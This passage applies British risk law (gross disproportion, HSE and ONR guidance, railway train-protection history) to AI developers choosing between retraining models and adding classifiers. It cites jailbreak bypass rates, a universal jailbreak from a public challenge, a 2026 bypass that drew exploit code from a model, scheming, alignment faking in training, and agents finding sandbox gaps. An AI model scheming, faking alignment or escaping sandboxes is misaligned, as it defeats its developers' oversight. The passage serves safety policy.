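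| Measure | Effect on the dangerous knowledge | Closest level in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run on filtered text | Removes much of it, if the filter works | Elimination, or reduction at source |
| Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge | Weakens it, perhaps reversibly | Uncertain |
| Refusal training | Leaves it in place | Active safeguard |
| Classifier | Leaves it in place | Active safeguard |
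| Account vetting | Leaves it in place and limits who can reach it | Administrative control |

Refusal training has one advantage over a classifier on the same level. It stays with the weights wherever they are used, so it still works if an engineer misconfigures the service and the classifier stops running. This has some value, but it falls well short of removing the hazard.

Even a new pretraining run may not remove the hazard completely. The Forum warns that a model could work out a dangerous synthesis by combining general chemistry with unrelated techniques, each harmless on its own. Filtering out everything that might contribute would also make the model much less useful to doctors and scientists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also argues, from a safety engineering perspective, that developers cannot fully design out knowledge of chemical and biological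 weapons because the pretraining data is so large. It concludes that they should add trained refusals and further guardrails, and document the risk that remains.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise developers for arguing that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test too, but they justify an aircraft's safety mainly by the decisions they made throughout its design. The criticism is fair, so a developer should probably record why it left dangerous text in the training data as well as how often the finished model refuses.

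That decision is much easier to get right early. Stephens and Round found that inherently safer options usually have to be built in at the start, because adding them later means undoing parts of the design. Filtering the training text costs about $130,000 before a training run, but doing it afterwards means repeating the run for another $400m. HSE accepts that an old plant may reasonably remain more dangerous than a new one, partly because retrofitting costs more. The preference for removal therefore applies most strongly to models that have not yet been trained.

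For a model in service, the preference may not even favor one option over the other. Stephens and Round tried a simplified procedure on the early design of an oil and gas project, and in many cases the engineers could not tell which option was inherently safer. Some options mixed elements from different levels of the ranking. When the engineers could tell, the project always adopted the inherently safer option. A developer choosing between refusal training and a classifier can't tell either, since both are active safeguards, so it has to compare how well they work.

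### How much each one stops

In a study Anthropic published in 2025, Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without added classifiers. With training alone, the model let through 86% of them. With classifiers added, 4.4% got through, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past training alone.

Refusal training may remove more of the risk than the 14% in these figures, because the test included many of the attacks known to work best against trained models and left out the plain requests that such models refuse easily. The test also used a model from October 2024. GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks suggest that better training can stop many more attacks, although the two companies used different attacks.

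People have had more success against classifiers than the automated test suggests. In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic challenged anyone to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past the first question. Four got past all eight, on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack. A program told contestants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the recipe to find out whether it worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could have updated them.

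The newer design has done better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no attack that drew out all eight answers in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is good evidence that the classifiers can stop someone who needs help with every stage of making a weapon, but weaker evidence that they can stop a trained chemist who needs only one step, because an attack that obtained one answer would not have counted as a success.

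Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 90% chance in 50. Real attempts are not independent, but a classifier that stops 95% of attempts could still remove much less than 95% of the harm. The developer can reduce this shortfall by acting on repeated flags, since 49 blocked attempts to obtain a nerve-agent recipe would justify suspending an account.

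### Which threats each option reaches

All these tests concern people who use the developer's own service. The two options differ more when the danger comes from somewhere else.

| Threat | Retraining | External safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through the service | Reduces it | Reduce it, and the developer can update them quickly |
| Stolen weights | Refusals are easy to remove; missing knowledge is harder to restore | Give no protection once the thief has a copy |
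| Insiders | Helps unless they can reach another version of the model | Help unless they can switch them off |
| A model acting on its own | Can make harmful behaviour less common | Can limit what the model is able to do |
| Published weights | Protects later releases only | Cannot be attached to existing copies |

A thief who copies the weights escapes the classifiers and account checks, and anyone capable of stealing a frontier model could probably afford to train away its refusals. Filtered pretraining should last longer, because the thief would have to supply the missing knowledge. Retraining, whether to add refusals or to filter the pretraining data, helps only if the developer finishes it before the theft.

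Insiders are harder to generalise about. An engineer who maintains the classifiers may be able to turn them off. Retraining the public model does not stop an employee who can use an older checkpoint or a version without safeguards. Companies have good reasons to keep such versions. Anthropic, for example, graded the answers in its public demonstration by comparing them with answers from an internal model that had no safeguards. Access controls inside the company, such as requiring two people to approve the use of that model, would protect against insiders better than retraining the public model would.

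When a model acts on its own, a chemistry classifier is of little use, because the dangerous step may be an ordinary command sent to another computer. The relevant external safeguards limit what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum lists sandboxes that restrict network access, human approval before code runs, and time limits on independent work. Training acts closer to the source of the problem. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which training cut scheming (secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%.

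A tenfold reduction is valuable, but at a rate just under 1%, a million opportunities to scheme would still produce nearly 10,000 cases. The Forum also warns that a model might behave well in training to avoid being changed, and then the test would overstate the improvement. A sandbox works whatever the model's aims, but only if it has no gaps, and OpenAI's agents found gaps more than once in 2026. Scheming is the best reason to use both options, since each protects against a failure of the other.

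Once the weights are published, the developer cannot reduce the risk from existing copies by retraining the model or adding classifiers. Only the people who run the downloaded copies can add classifiers to them. A retrained version protects only against people who switch to it, and someone planning an attack would keep the old one. The test therefore cannot require either measure as a way to reduce that risk. It makes a difference before release, when the developer can still filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests or keep the weights private.

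Publishing the model also weakens the case for safeguards on the developer's own service. If anyone can download the same model, a classifier on the hosted version should get credit only for stopping attackers who could not run a copy themselves.

HSE wants duty-holders to assess hazards together rather than in isolation. The developer should therefore add up the harm that each option removes across all these threats. It would underestimate the benefit of retraining if it counted only misuse through its service, and would see no benefit in classifiers if it considered only theft.

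### The same two measures in a different order

This example again uses the model with $1,000m of expected harm. Classifiers would remove 90% of the harm for $50m, and retraining would remove 80% for $300m. Both costs fall within the ranges worked out earlier. We assume for now that the effects are independent, so retraining stops 80% of whatever the classifiers miss. The disproportion factor is 3.

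| Measure | Added to | Cost | Harm removed | Cost / harm removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Present model | $50m | $900m | 0.06 | Required |
| Retraining | Present model | $300m | $800m | 0.38 | Required |
| Retraining | Model with classifiers | $300m | $80m | 3.75 | May refuse |
| Classifiers | Retrained model | $50m | $180m | 0.28 | Required |
| Both together | Present model | $350m | $980m | 0.36 | Required |

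Each measure easily passes the test on its own. But once the classifiers are running, only $100m of harm remains, and retraining would remove $80m of it for $300m. The cost-to-benefit ratio of 3.75 exceeds the factor, so the developer may stop at classifiers. If it had retrained first, $200m of harm would have remained, and it would have had to add the classifiers too. Starting with classifiers therefore costs $50m and leaves $100m of harm, while starting with retraining costs $350m and leaves $20m.

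At a factor of 10, the order no longer matters, because the ratio of 3.75 is well below it and the developer has to do both. Ten is the usual factor for high risks to the public, so on these figures the developer in the nerve-agent case would have to retrain even with classifiers in place.

The developer might reply that if classifiers cut the risk by nine-tenths, the factor for any further measure should also fall, from 10 towards 3, where retraining fails the test. The factor does rise with the level of risk in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document on major chemical hazards. An inspector could answer that the main reason for a high factor is the possible death toll of an attack, which classifiers do not reduce even though they make an attack less likely. The inspector has the better argument, although a factor somewhat below 10 would be reasonable.

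Even at a factor of 3, a small error in the classifier estimate could overturn the case for refusing to retrain. If the classifiers removed 87.5% of the harm instead of 90%, retraining would remove $100m of harm and the ratio would fall to 3, so the developer could no longer refuse. The sensitivity analysis that HSE expects would show this, because no existing test could measure a classifier's effect on real harm to within 2.5 percentage points. A developer that wanted to refuse retraining would therefore need a ratio far above the limit.

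Even if the developer were justified in refusing the $300m run, it would not be excused from cheaper retraining. Suppose a post-training update cost $34m in computing and $20m in lost profit from capability regression, and removed only a quarter of the harm that the classifiers missed. The update would cost $54m for $25m of benefit, a ratio of about 2.2, so the developer would have to do it.

### When both measures miss the same attacks

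Assuming that the classifier and the trained refusals fail independently is convenient, but it probably overstates how much risk they remove together. People who get past a classifier tend to be skilled and patient, so they are also more likely to get past trained refusals.

Suppose careless attackers account for $750m of the expected harm and skilled ones for $250m. Both measures stop every careless attacker. Classifiers also stop 60% of the harm from skilled attackers, and retraining stops 20%. The totals are still 90% and 80%. But the $100m of harm that remains after adding classifiers now comes entirely from skilled attackers, and retraining removes only a fifth of it. The developer would pay $300m to prevent $20m of harm, a ratio of 15, so it could refuse to retrain even under a disproportion factor of 10.

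In general, the outcome depends on what share of the harm missed by the classifiers retraining would remove.

| Share of missed harm that retraining removes | Added benefit | Cost / added benefit | At a factor of 3 | At a factor of 10 | Ratio for both measures together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100m | 3 | Just required | Required | 0.35 |
| 80% (independent) | $80m | 3.75 | May refuse | Required | 0.36 |
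| 30% | $30m | 10 | May refuse | Just required | 0.38 |
| 20% | $20m | 15 | May refuse | May refuse | 0.38 |
| 0% | None | No limit | May refuse | May refuse | 0.39 |

The case in the top row is possible when the missed harm comes from a threat that classifiers cannot reach. If it came entirely from stolen weights, a new pretraining run on filtered text might remove most of it. Refusal training would remove very little, because the thief could undo it. The developer therefore needs to know where the remaining harm comes from before choosing which kind of retraining to consider.

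Anthropic's figures of 86% and 4.4% compare training alone with training and classifiers together, so they cannot show how far the two measures overlap. Safeguards that work in different ways, like Anthropic's probes and separate classifiers, seem less likely to miss the same attacks. A probe and a trained refusal may have more in common, since both depend on how the model represents a request internally, and a disguise that changes that representation could defeat both.

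The developer can measure the overlap. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because safeguards that work alone can fail in combination. A red team could collect attacks that get past the classifiers and try them on a small version of the model that has been given the proposed training. If the training stopped less than 30% of them, weighted by potential harm, the $300m run would fail the gross-disproportion test even at a factor of 10. The trial would cost far less than the run, although a result from a small model might not hold for a large one.

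### Two ways to read the guidance

The regulators' guidance supports two different answers to the worked example. HSE measures every option against the present situation, and its withdrawn circular told inspectors to judge each option or combination against the same baseline. If a developer evaluates classifiers and retraining as a package in this way, together they cost 0.36 times the harm they remove and leave the lowest residual risk. This reading therefore favours retraining the model as well as adding classifiers.

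ONR describes the usual test differently, as weighing the sacrifice of "a further safety measure" against the risk reduction it would achieve. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical hazards, operators likewise had to list what more they could do and explain why they had not done it. The guidance used a separate ratio of cost to benefit for each measure. On this stepwise reading, a developer that already runs classifiers considers only what retraining would add. At a factor of 3, it may refuse to retrain, so this reading favours external safeguards, which are usually the cheaper and faster first step.

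HSE's text, read literally, gives more support to the package reading. That reading also avoids rejecting measures that work only together. Banning a user achieves little without identity checks, because the user can open a new account under a false name. Identity checks are also of little use if nobody is banned. Suppose each measure costs $40m and removes $10m of harm alone, while the two together remove $200m. Each has a ratio of 4 and would fail at a factor of 3, but the pair has a ratio of 0.4, so a developer that considered one measure at a time would wrongly reject both.

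Taken literally, however, the package reading leads to absurd results. The classifiers remove so much risk for their cost that almost any measure could pass if combined with them. If a retraining run cost $2,600m and removed only $1m of additional harm, the package would still have a ratio of 2.9. It would also leave the lowest residual risk, so the developer would have to pay for it even at a factor of 3. The table above shows the same weakness, because the ratio for both measures together hardly changes as the benefit of retraining falls from $100m to nothing. Asquith weighed the risk against the measures "necessary" for averting it, and a court would be unlikely to find a nearly worthless training run justified because the classifiers were excellent.

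The stepwise reading avoids this by comparing each measure's cost with the additional harm that measure prevents. Its main weakness is that a developer can choose the order, so an inspector might suspect a company of installing a cheap safeguard first to make a better one fail the test. In the worked example the suspicion would be unfair, because the classifiers do remove $900m of harm, and retraining could not prevent that same harm again, whatever the order. The suspicion would be justified if the developer overstated how much harm its first measure removed, because that would reduce the apparent benefit of the next measure.

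The two readings can be reconciled. The developer should measure the cost and benefit of every option and combination from the present situation, as HSE says, and then start with the safest, as ONR advises. It may move from a safer option to a cheaper one only if

(*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*B*₂ − *B*₁) > *D*

where *C*₂ and *B*₂ are the cost and benefit of the safer option, and *C*₁ and *B*₁ those of the cheaper one. This amounts to choosing the option with the largest value of *D* × *B* − *C*.

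| Option | *D* × *B* − *C* at a factor of 3 | At a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | $2,650m | $8,950m |
| Retraining | $2,100m | $7,700m |
| Both | $2,590m | $9,450m |

At a disproportion factor of 3, the developer may stop at classifiers, but at a factor of 10 it has to adopt both measures. The order in which it considers them doesn't change this result, as long as it compares them before spending the money. Using the same method, the developer also accepts the pair of account controls, because it considers them together, and rejects the $2,600m run.

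Neither HSE nor ONR sets out this formula, but it fits what they say. HSE requires the combination with the lowest residual risk "provided grossly disproportionate costs are not incurred", and the extra $300m for retraining can be grossly disproportionate even when the total cost is not. A strict inspector could still insist on the package reading. The developer's best reply would be that the duty concerns what a precaution achieves, and that money spent on one precaution does not show the value of another.

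The developer can refuse to retrain on these grounds only while the classifiers remain in use. HSE lets a duty-holder relax its controls when circumstances change, but only if the risk stays as low as is reasonably practicable. If the developer switched off the classifiers to save computing power or to please its users, the benefit of retraining would rise from $80m back to $800m, and the developer would have no grounds for refusing either measure.

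## Time: interim safeguards, remaining service life and the next training run

Comparing classifiers with retraining only by cost and harm removed leaves out how long each takes. A developer can often add a new classifier within weeks, but a deep retraining takes months, and the model may be close to retirement by the time the new weights are ready. British regulators have dealt with a similar problem in ageing factories and power stations, where a safer design exists but rebuilding the plant would take a long time.

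### Rules for plant already in operation

HSE gives four reasons why an existing plant may lawfully remain riskier than a new one. A safety measure may be impractical to fit to a plant that is already built, or may cost more than it would have at the design stage. Installing it may put people at risk. The plant may also have too few years left for the measure to do much good.

All four can apply to a deployed model. Filtering its training text now would require a new pretraining run, and retraining can make the model worse at something important. Most models are also retired within a year or two.

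For these reasons, the developer may not have to take a particular measure, but it cannot do nothing. HSE tells operators to compare an old plant with current good practice and, where they cannot reasonably bring it fully up to date, to look for partial solutions or alternatives. It also expects them to reassess the plant whenever a standard rises. A measure that is too expensive across a whole system may still be reasonable where the risk is highest or the work cheapest. A developer with five models that share the nerve-agent flaw might therefore have to retrain the most capable one, even if it could justify relying on a classifier for the other four.

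ONR also advises that a duty-holder can sometimes fit a simple, quick option for an early benefit and follow it with a more complete one. Suppose a model causes $1,000m of expected harm a year, a classifier that stops 90% of it takes two weeks to install, and retraining takes four months. The classifier would prevent about $260m of expected harm before the retrained model was ready.

ONR does not generally accept a higher risk just because it is temporary. If a risk becomes unacceptable, ONR expects the duty-holder to reduce it as quickly as is reasonably practicable. Retraining would not justify a developer leaving its model unprotected for four months.

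### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case of a developer withdrawing a model and bringing it back with a new safeguard took place in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of their report and placed export controls on both models on 12 June.

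Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes the company's account of that day. The directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Willison's script, which called Fable 5 about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived.

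The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

Anthropic has not published what the suspension cost. If a model earned $2bn in profit a year, 18 days offline would cost about $100m. Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8, and if that preserved three-quarters of the profit, the loss would be about $25m. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people and a disproportion factor of 10, the test would require a withdrawal at that cost only if the chance of the attack during those 18 days were at least 1 in 940, or roughly 2% a year. A developer with the nerve-agent problem could withdraw much less by refusing only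 the customers who need detailed chemistry. If those customers brought in $20m of profit a year, refusing them for two weeks would cost less than $1m, and the test would require it if it reduced the chance of the attack by about 1 in 30,000.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was suspended, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model after four months would probably lose more customers permanently. The suspension also took Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it to defend their systems. Some waited two weeks to get it back, and under HSE's rules any added danger to health or safety during the wait would reduce the benefit of withdrawal.

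Anthropic reviewed the report, trained the external classifier and deployed it within 19 days, including some time spent on discussions with the government. A full post-training round would have taken weeks to months. Retraining the shared weights could also have removed an ability useful to defenders using Mythos 5, whereas the classifier on Fable 5 did not affect that ability.

The main side effect was that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Only flagged requests go to Opus, so 9to5Google's *Claude Fable 5 is making a dramatic return with ‘extraordinarily strong’ safeguards* overstated the change when it suggested that the returning model "might just be Opus 4.8 in a mask". Anthropic also reduced some kinds of false positive over the summer. By September, it was letting users of Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, the broad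 kind of work that the June bypass had unlocked. If Anthropic had trained that ability out of the weights in June, it would have had to train it back in. A classifier is much easier to reverse, which is valuable while a developer is still unsure how dangerous an ability is.

The suspension also shows the value of preparing access controls in advance. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to shut out Americans too because it could not tell them apart. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality could have obeyed the order while still serving Americans.

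The case is weak evidence of what the British test would require, because a government order forced the withdrawal, with no prior assessment of reasonable practicability. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, neither the suspension nor the new classifier removed much risk, and the test would probably have required neither. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but anyone with access to those models and the report could check it.

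Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for judging how urgent a bypass is. It would score how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily someone could discover it. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. This is close to ONR's advice to fit the quick option first. The scale could give an inspector some evidence of how much harm a delay would allow, although it does not estimate probabilities.

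### Train protection on British railways

A much older case shows what can happen to an interim safeguard over decades. In the 1980s, British Rail wanted to prevent accidents in which drivers passed red signals. Most trains had a device that sounded a warning and braked if the driver did not respond, but a driver could cancel the warning and carry on. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) monitors a train's speed continuously and brakes whenever it is too high. British Rail piloted ATP on two routes and planned to install it across the network.

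In March 1995, the transport secretary decided against fitting ATP across the network. He said in a written answer, recorded in Parliament's official record, Hansard (1995), that ATP would prevent accidents responsible for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that the costs far outweighed the benefits. HSE had advised that fitting it across the network was not reasonably practicable. The industry instead developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which uses track loops at selected signals to stop a train that passes a red light or approaches it too fast. Hansard (2002) records that regulations made in 1999 required ATP where it was reasonably practicable and TPWS everywhere else by the end of 2003.

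In a 2013 paper on the economics of railway safety, Evans estimated the costs and benefits of both systems over 20 years. The last two rows below are calculated from his figures, with savings on damage and disruption deducted from the cost, as HSE requires.

| | ATP, rejected in 1995 | TPWS, fitted in 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482m | £550m |
| Damage and disruption avoided | £32m | £40m |
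| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m |
| Value placed on preventing one death | £0.784m | £1.25m |
| Net cost per death prevented, counting injuries as fractions of a death | £14m | £11m |
| Net cost / safety benefit | 18 | 8.6 |

At a disproportion factor of 10, ATP fails the test and TPWS passes, which appears to justify both decisions. But the ATP appraisal discounted future benefits at 8% a year, while the TPWS appraisal did not discount them. If each system's costs fall at the start and its benefits arrive evenly, HSE's present discount rates give a ratio of about 10 for both. Evans also thinks the 1994 estimate for ATP was too low. The test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer TPWS at its final price, and he points out that Parliament avoided the question by making TPWS compulsory.

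TPWS at first looked like much better value. Hansard (2000) gives an official estimate of £130m to £155m from August 1999 and an industry estimate of about £330m a year later. At £550m, the stop-gap cost about as much as the system it replaced had been expected to cost, before allowing for inflation. A developer that rejects retraining because a classifier is cheap should likewise redo the comparison once it knows the classifier's actual cost.

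Crashes at Southall in 1997, which killed seven people, and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, which killed 31, kept the argument going. In both cases a train had passed a red signal. Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen led a joint inquiry into train protection and reported in March 2001. According to Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*, they endorsed TPWS as a suitable stop-gap but had considerable reservations about how well it would work. They expected it to reduce the likelihood of deaths from passed signals by about two-thirds, and noted that it would have prevented the crash at Ladbroke Grove but not the one at Southall. They also concluded that cancelling TPWS in favour of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a modern form of ATP, would not bring ETCS any sooner.

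In their inquiry, Uff and Cullen worried that TPWS would delay the full system, ETCS. Passenger groups feared that companies that had just paid for TPWS would wait until their signals and trains wore out, which could postpone ETCS for 30 years. Uff and Cullen therefore called for regulations with fixed dates, requiring all trains running at over 100mph to have ETCS by 2010. They accepted that this would cost many times more than cost-benefit analysis could support, but held that such analysis should not be the only criterion.

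That timetable failed. An industry report in 2002 put the cost of an accelerated programme at £75m for each life saved, about five times the figure for ATP. The cost per life was so high because TPWS would already have removed most of the risk. HSE's economic review, *Train Protection*, also advised against the timetable. By 2003, the case for the new system rested mainly on benefits other than safety. Hansard (2003) gives its cost as £3.7bn over 40 years and its benefits as £7.5bn, of which only £347m came from safety.

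The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates railway safety, still takes this view. ORR (2021) explained that because TPWS had succeeded, fitting ETCS purely to protect trains was not reasonably practicable, but that replacing worn-out signalling was still an opportunity to fit it. ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) estimates that TPWS removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing signals at danger on the main line, where nobody has died in such an accident since the 1999 regulations took effect. TPWS was supposed to last until 2009 at the latest, but ORR expects it to be needed for many more years.

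The passenger groups were right about the delay, but the safety record suggests that few people, if any, have died because of it. Some drivers have weakened TPWS by resetting it and driving on without permission, but drivers don't try to crash, so two decades without a death are good evidence that the system works. A clean record is less reassuring for an AI classifier, because attackers look for ways past it and share what they find. Six months without an incident is little evidence of how the classifier will do against next year's attacks.

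### Whether a model near retirement is worth retraining

A safety measure does less good if the thing it protects will soon close. In HSE's example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run, eliminating the risk of an explosion was worth £9,283. With one year left, it would be worth £371. A developer can make the same argument about a model due for withdrawal within months, and the argument is stronger than it looks because retraining also takes time. Write *b* for the harm that retraining would prevent each year, *L* for the remaining service life and *t* for the time needed to retrain, both in years. The benefit is then

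*b* × (*L* − *t*)

Suppose classifiers already protect the model, and retraining it would cost $300m, take four months and prevent a further $80m of harm a year.

| Remaining service life | Time protected | Harm prevented | Cost / harm prevented | At a factor of 3 | At a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | $13m | 22.5 | May refuse | May refuse |
| 12 months | 8 months | $53m | 5.6 | May refuse | Required |
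| 24 months | 20 months | $133m | 2.25 | Required | Required |

At a factor of 10, the developer must retrain if the model will stay in service for at least eight and a half months. At a factor of 3, the minimum is 19 months.

The argument's arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on a retirement date that the developer controls. A developer could refuse to retrain because the model has six months left, then extend its life by six months, and do this twice more. Each refusal would look justified, with a ratio of 22.5. But the model would have served for 24 months, and over that period retraining would have passed the test even at a factor of 3. HSE warns against this mistake when it tells duty-holders to consider the full picture and not a hazard "in a slice of time".

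ONR accepts arguments based on a facility's limited remaining life only when the end of that life is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years ahead. The remaining life must also be short compared with the design life, and the duty-holder must keep monitoring the plant and updating its case with current data. If ONR judges the risk intolerable, it expects the duty-holder to stop operating, unless there is no safer alternative.

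Ten years would cover the whole life of any current model, so the proportion is more useful to an AI developer than the figure itself. Ten years is a quarter of the life of a reactor designed to run for 40 years, and a quarter of an 18-month service life is four and a half months. A retirement date would also have to be much firmer than the usual website announcement. The developer could write the date into customers' contracts and commit the chips to another model, which would make it expensive to delay retirement. Without such commitments, an inspector would have good reason to calculate the benefit over a longer life.

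A developer that cites a model's early retirement as a reason not to retrain it should also consider retiring it even sooner. Withdrawing the model three months earlier prevents three months of harm and costs only the profit that its replacement would not recover. If a safer replacement is ready, earlier withdrawal may cost far less than retraining.

### One model or a product line

Retiring a model ends the risk only if its successor doesn't have the same flaw. Developers reuse much of their training text and many of their reinforcement learning environments, so the next model may well learn the same dangerous chemistry or unwanted behavior. If it does, customers move from one dangerous model to another, and the first model's remaining service life is largely irrelevant to how long the risk lasts.

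The developer would be partly right to treat each model as a separate installation, because changing an old model's weights does nothing for a successor trained from scratch. But some of the work on a fix carries over to the successor, including the filter, the repaired environments, the training examples and the tests. The developer should assess that work over the whole product line, and assess the training run on the old weights over the old model's remaining life.

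Suppose the reusable work costs $6m and prevents $25m of harm a year in any model trained with it. Over three years and several models, it would prevent $75m of harm, so the developer plainly has to do it. Applying the fix to the old weights might cost another $34m in computing. If the update arrived a month before the model's retirement, it would prevent only about $2m of harm. The ratio of cost to harm prevented would be about 17, even without counting the cost of lost capability, so under a factor of 10 the developer could refuse to update the old weights.

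ONR's approach to building several reactors to one design supports this division. If the overall risk is low and the timescale is reasonable, a company may base the next plant on the last one without reopening every settled safety argument. But it must take account of what it has learned from building and running the earlier plant, and may have to change the design. Likewise, an AI developer could reuse most of its safety case for a new model, but not the part that its red team has disproved.

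### The next training run as planned maintenance

A factory owner may be justified in refusing to close the plant just to fit a guard, but not in refusing to fit it during a maintenance shutdown, when only the extra downtime counts as a cost. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of planned maintenance is the next training run. The developer would pay for the chips, the staff and most of the testing anyway, so only the added cost of the fix counts.

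Timing greatly changes the result for measures that are expensive to retrofit. At a disproportion factor of 10, a separate $400m pretraining run to guard against an attack that would kill 1,000 people is compulsory only if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 1 in 58. Suppose the developer instead filters the text for a run it has already planned, and the filter, expert checks and any delay cost $5m in total. A reduction of 1 in 4,700 is then enough. If the filter also removed chemistry that paying customers need, the developer could add the lost profit to the cost, and that may be the largest item.

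The rule can also work in the developer's favour, because an interim safeguard can justify waiting for the next model. Suppose that a safer successor will replace the model from the table in ten months. Retraining the current model separately would take four months and cost $300m, so it would provide protection six months earlier. With classifiers running, those six months are worth $40m, which gives a cost-to-benefit ratio of 7.5. The developer could wait at a factor of 3 but would have to retrain at once at a factor of 10. Without classifiers, retraining would prevent $800m of harm a year, so the six months would be worth $400m and the developer would have to retrain under either factor.

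A developer may also be able to bring the planned run forward. It could then count the disadvantages of training earlier, such as a less refined recipe or higher chip prices, but not the cost of the run itself.

Railways replace their signals only every few decades, so a safety improvement left until renewal can be delayed that long. Frontier developers release new models every few months, although not every release involves a new pretraining run. They therefore have less excuse for missing an opportunity to make such improvements, because the opportunities arise far more often.

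### When an interim safeguard becomes an excuse

A classifier that works well reduces the benefit of retraining, and the developer may then never be required to retrain. The railways reached that position with TPWS, and ORR accepts it. So a duty-holder that keeps a temporary measure for a long time is not necessarily evading its duty.

The clearest sign of evasion is a new training run that leaves out the fix. Until then, the developer can point to the expense of a separate run. It loses that reason once it trains another model on the same unfiltered text or in the same faulty environments. It would then have to show that even the added cost of including the fix was grossly disproportionate, or that the fix would have removed something essential to the product. It could not fairly rely on the high cost of retrofitting the new model, because it created that cost itself. HSE's guidance does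 not deal with this situation directly, but a court would probably have little sympathy for a company that built a known fault into a new plant and then objected to the cost of removing it.

Neglect of the safeguard is another warning sign. Some TPWS equipment is now near the end of its design life, and older versions don't warn the driver when they stop detecting signals. ORR is pressing operators to consider newer versions that give this warning. Similarly, a developer that keeps an interim classifier for years has to keep testing it with new attacks, measure what gets through and recalculate the benefit of retraining. If a new jailbreak raised the share of harm that the classifier missed from 10% to 30%, the benefit of retraining in the earlier example would rise from $80m to $240m a year, and it might no longer be reasonable to refuse to retrain.

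The developer could guard against drift by recording, when it installs the classifier, which events would make it reconsider the decision. These could include the next pretraining run, any extension of the model's service life and any way of bypassing the classifier that works across many dangerous questions. Uff and Cullen wanted regulations because they did not trust the railway industry to keep to its own timetable. Nobody imposes such a timetable on AI developers, so an inspector would have to rely on the company's own written commitments and whether it had kept them.

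Retraining may never provide a permanent fix for some abilities. If a model needs to understand insecure code to write secure code, every later training run will teach it the same skill. The developer should then stop describing the classifier as interim and plan to run, test and replace it for as long as it sells models with that skill.
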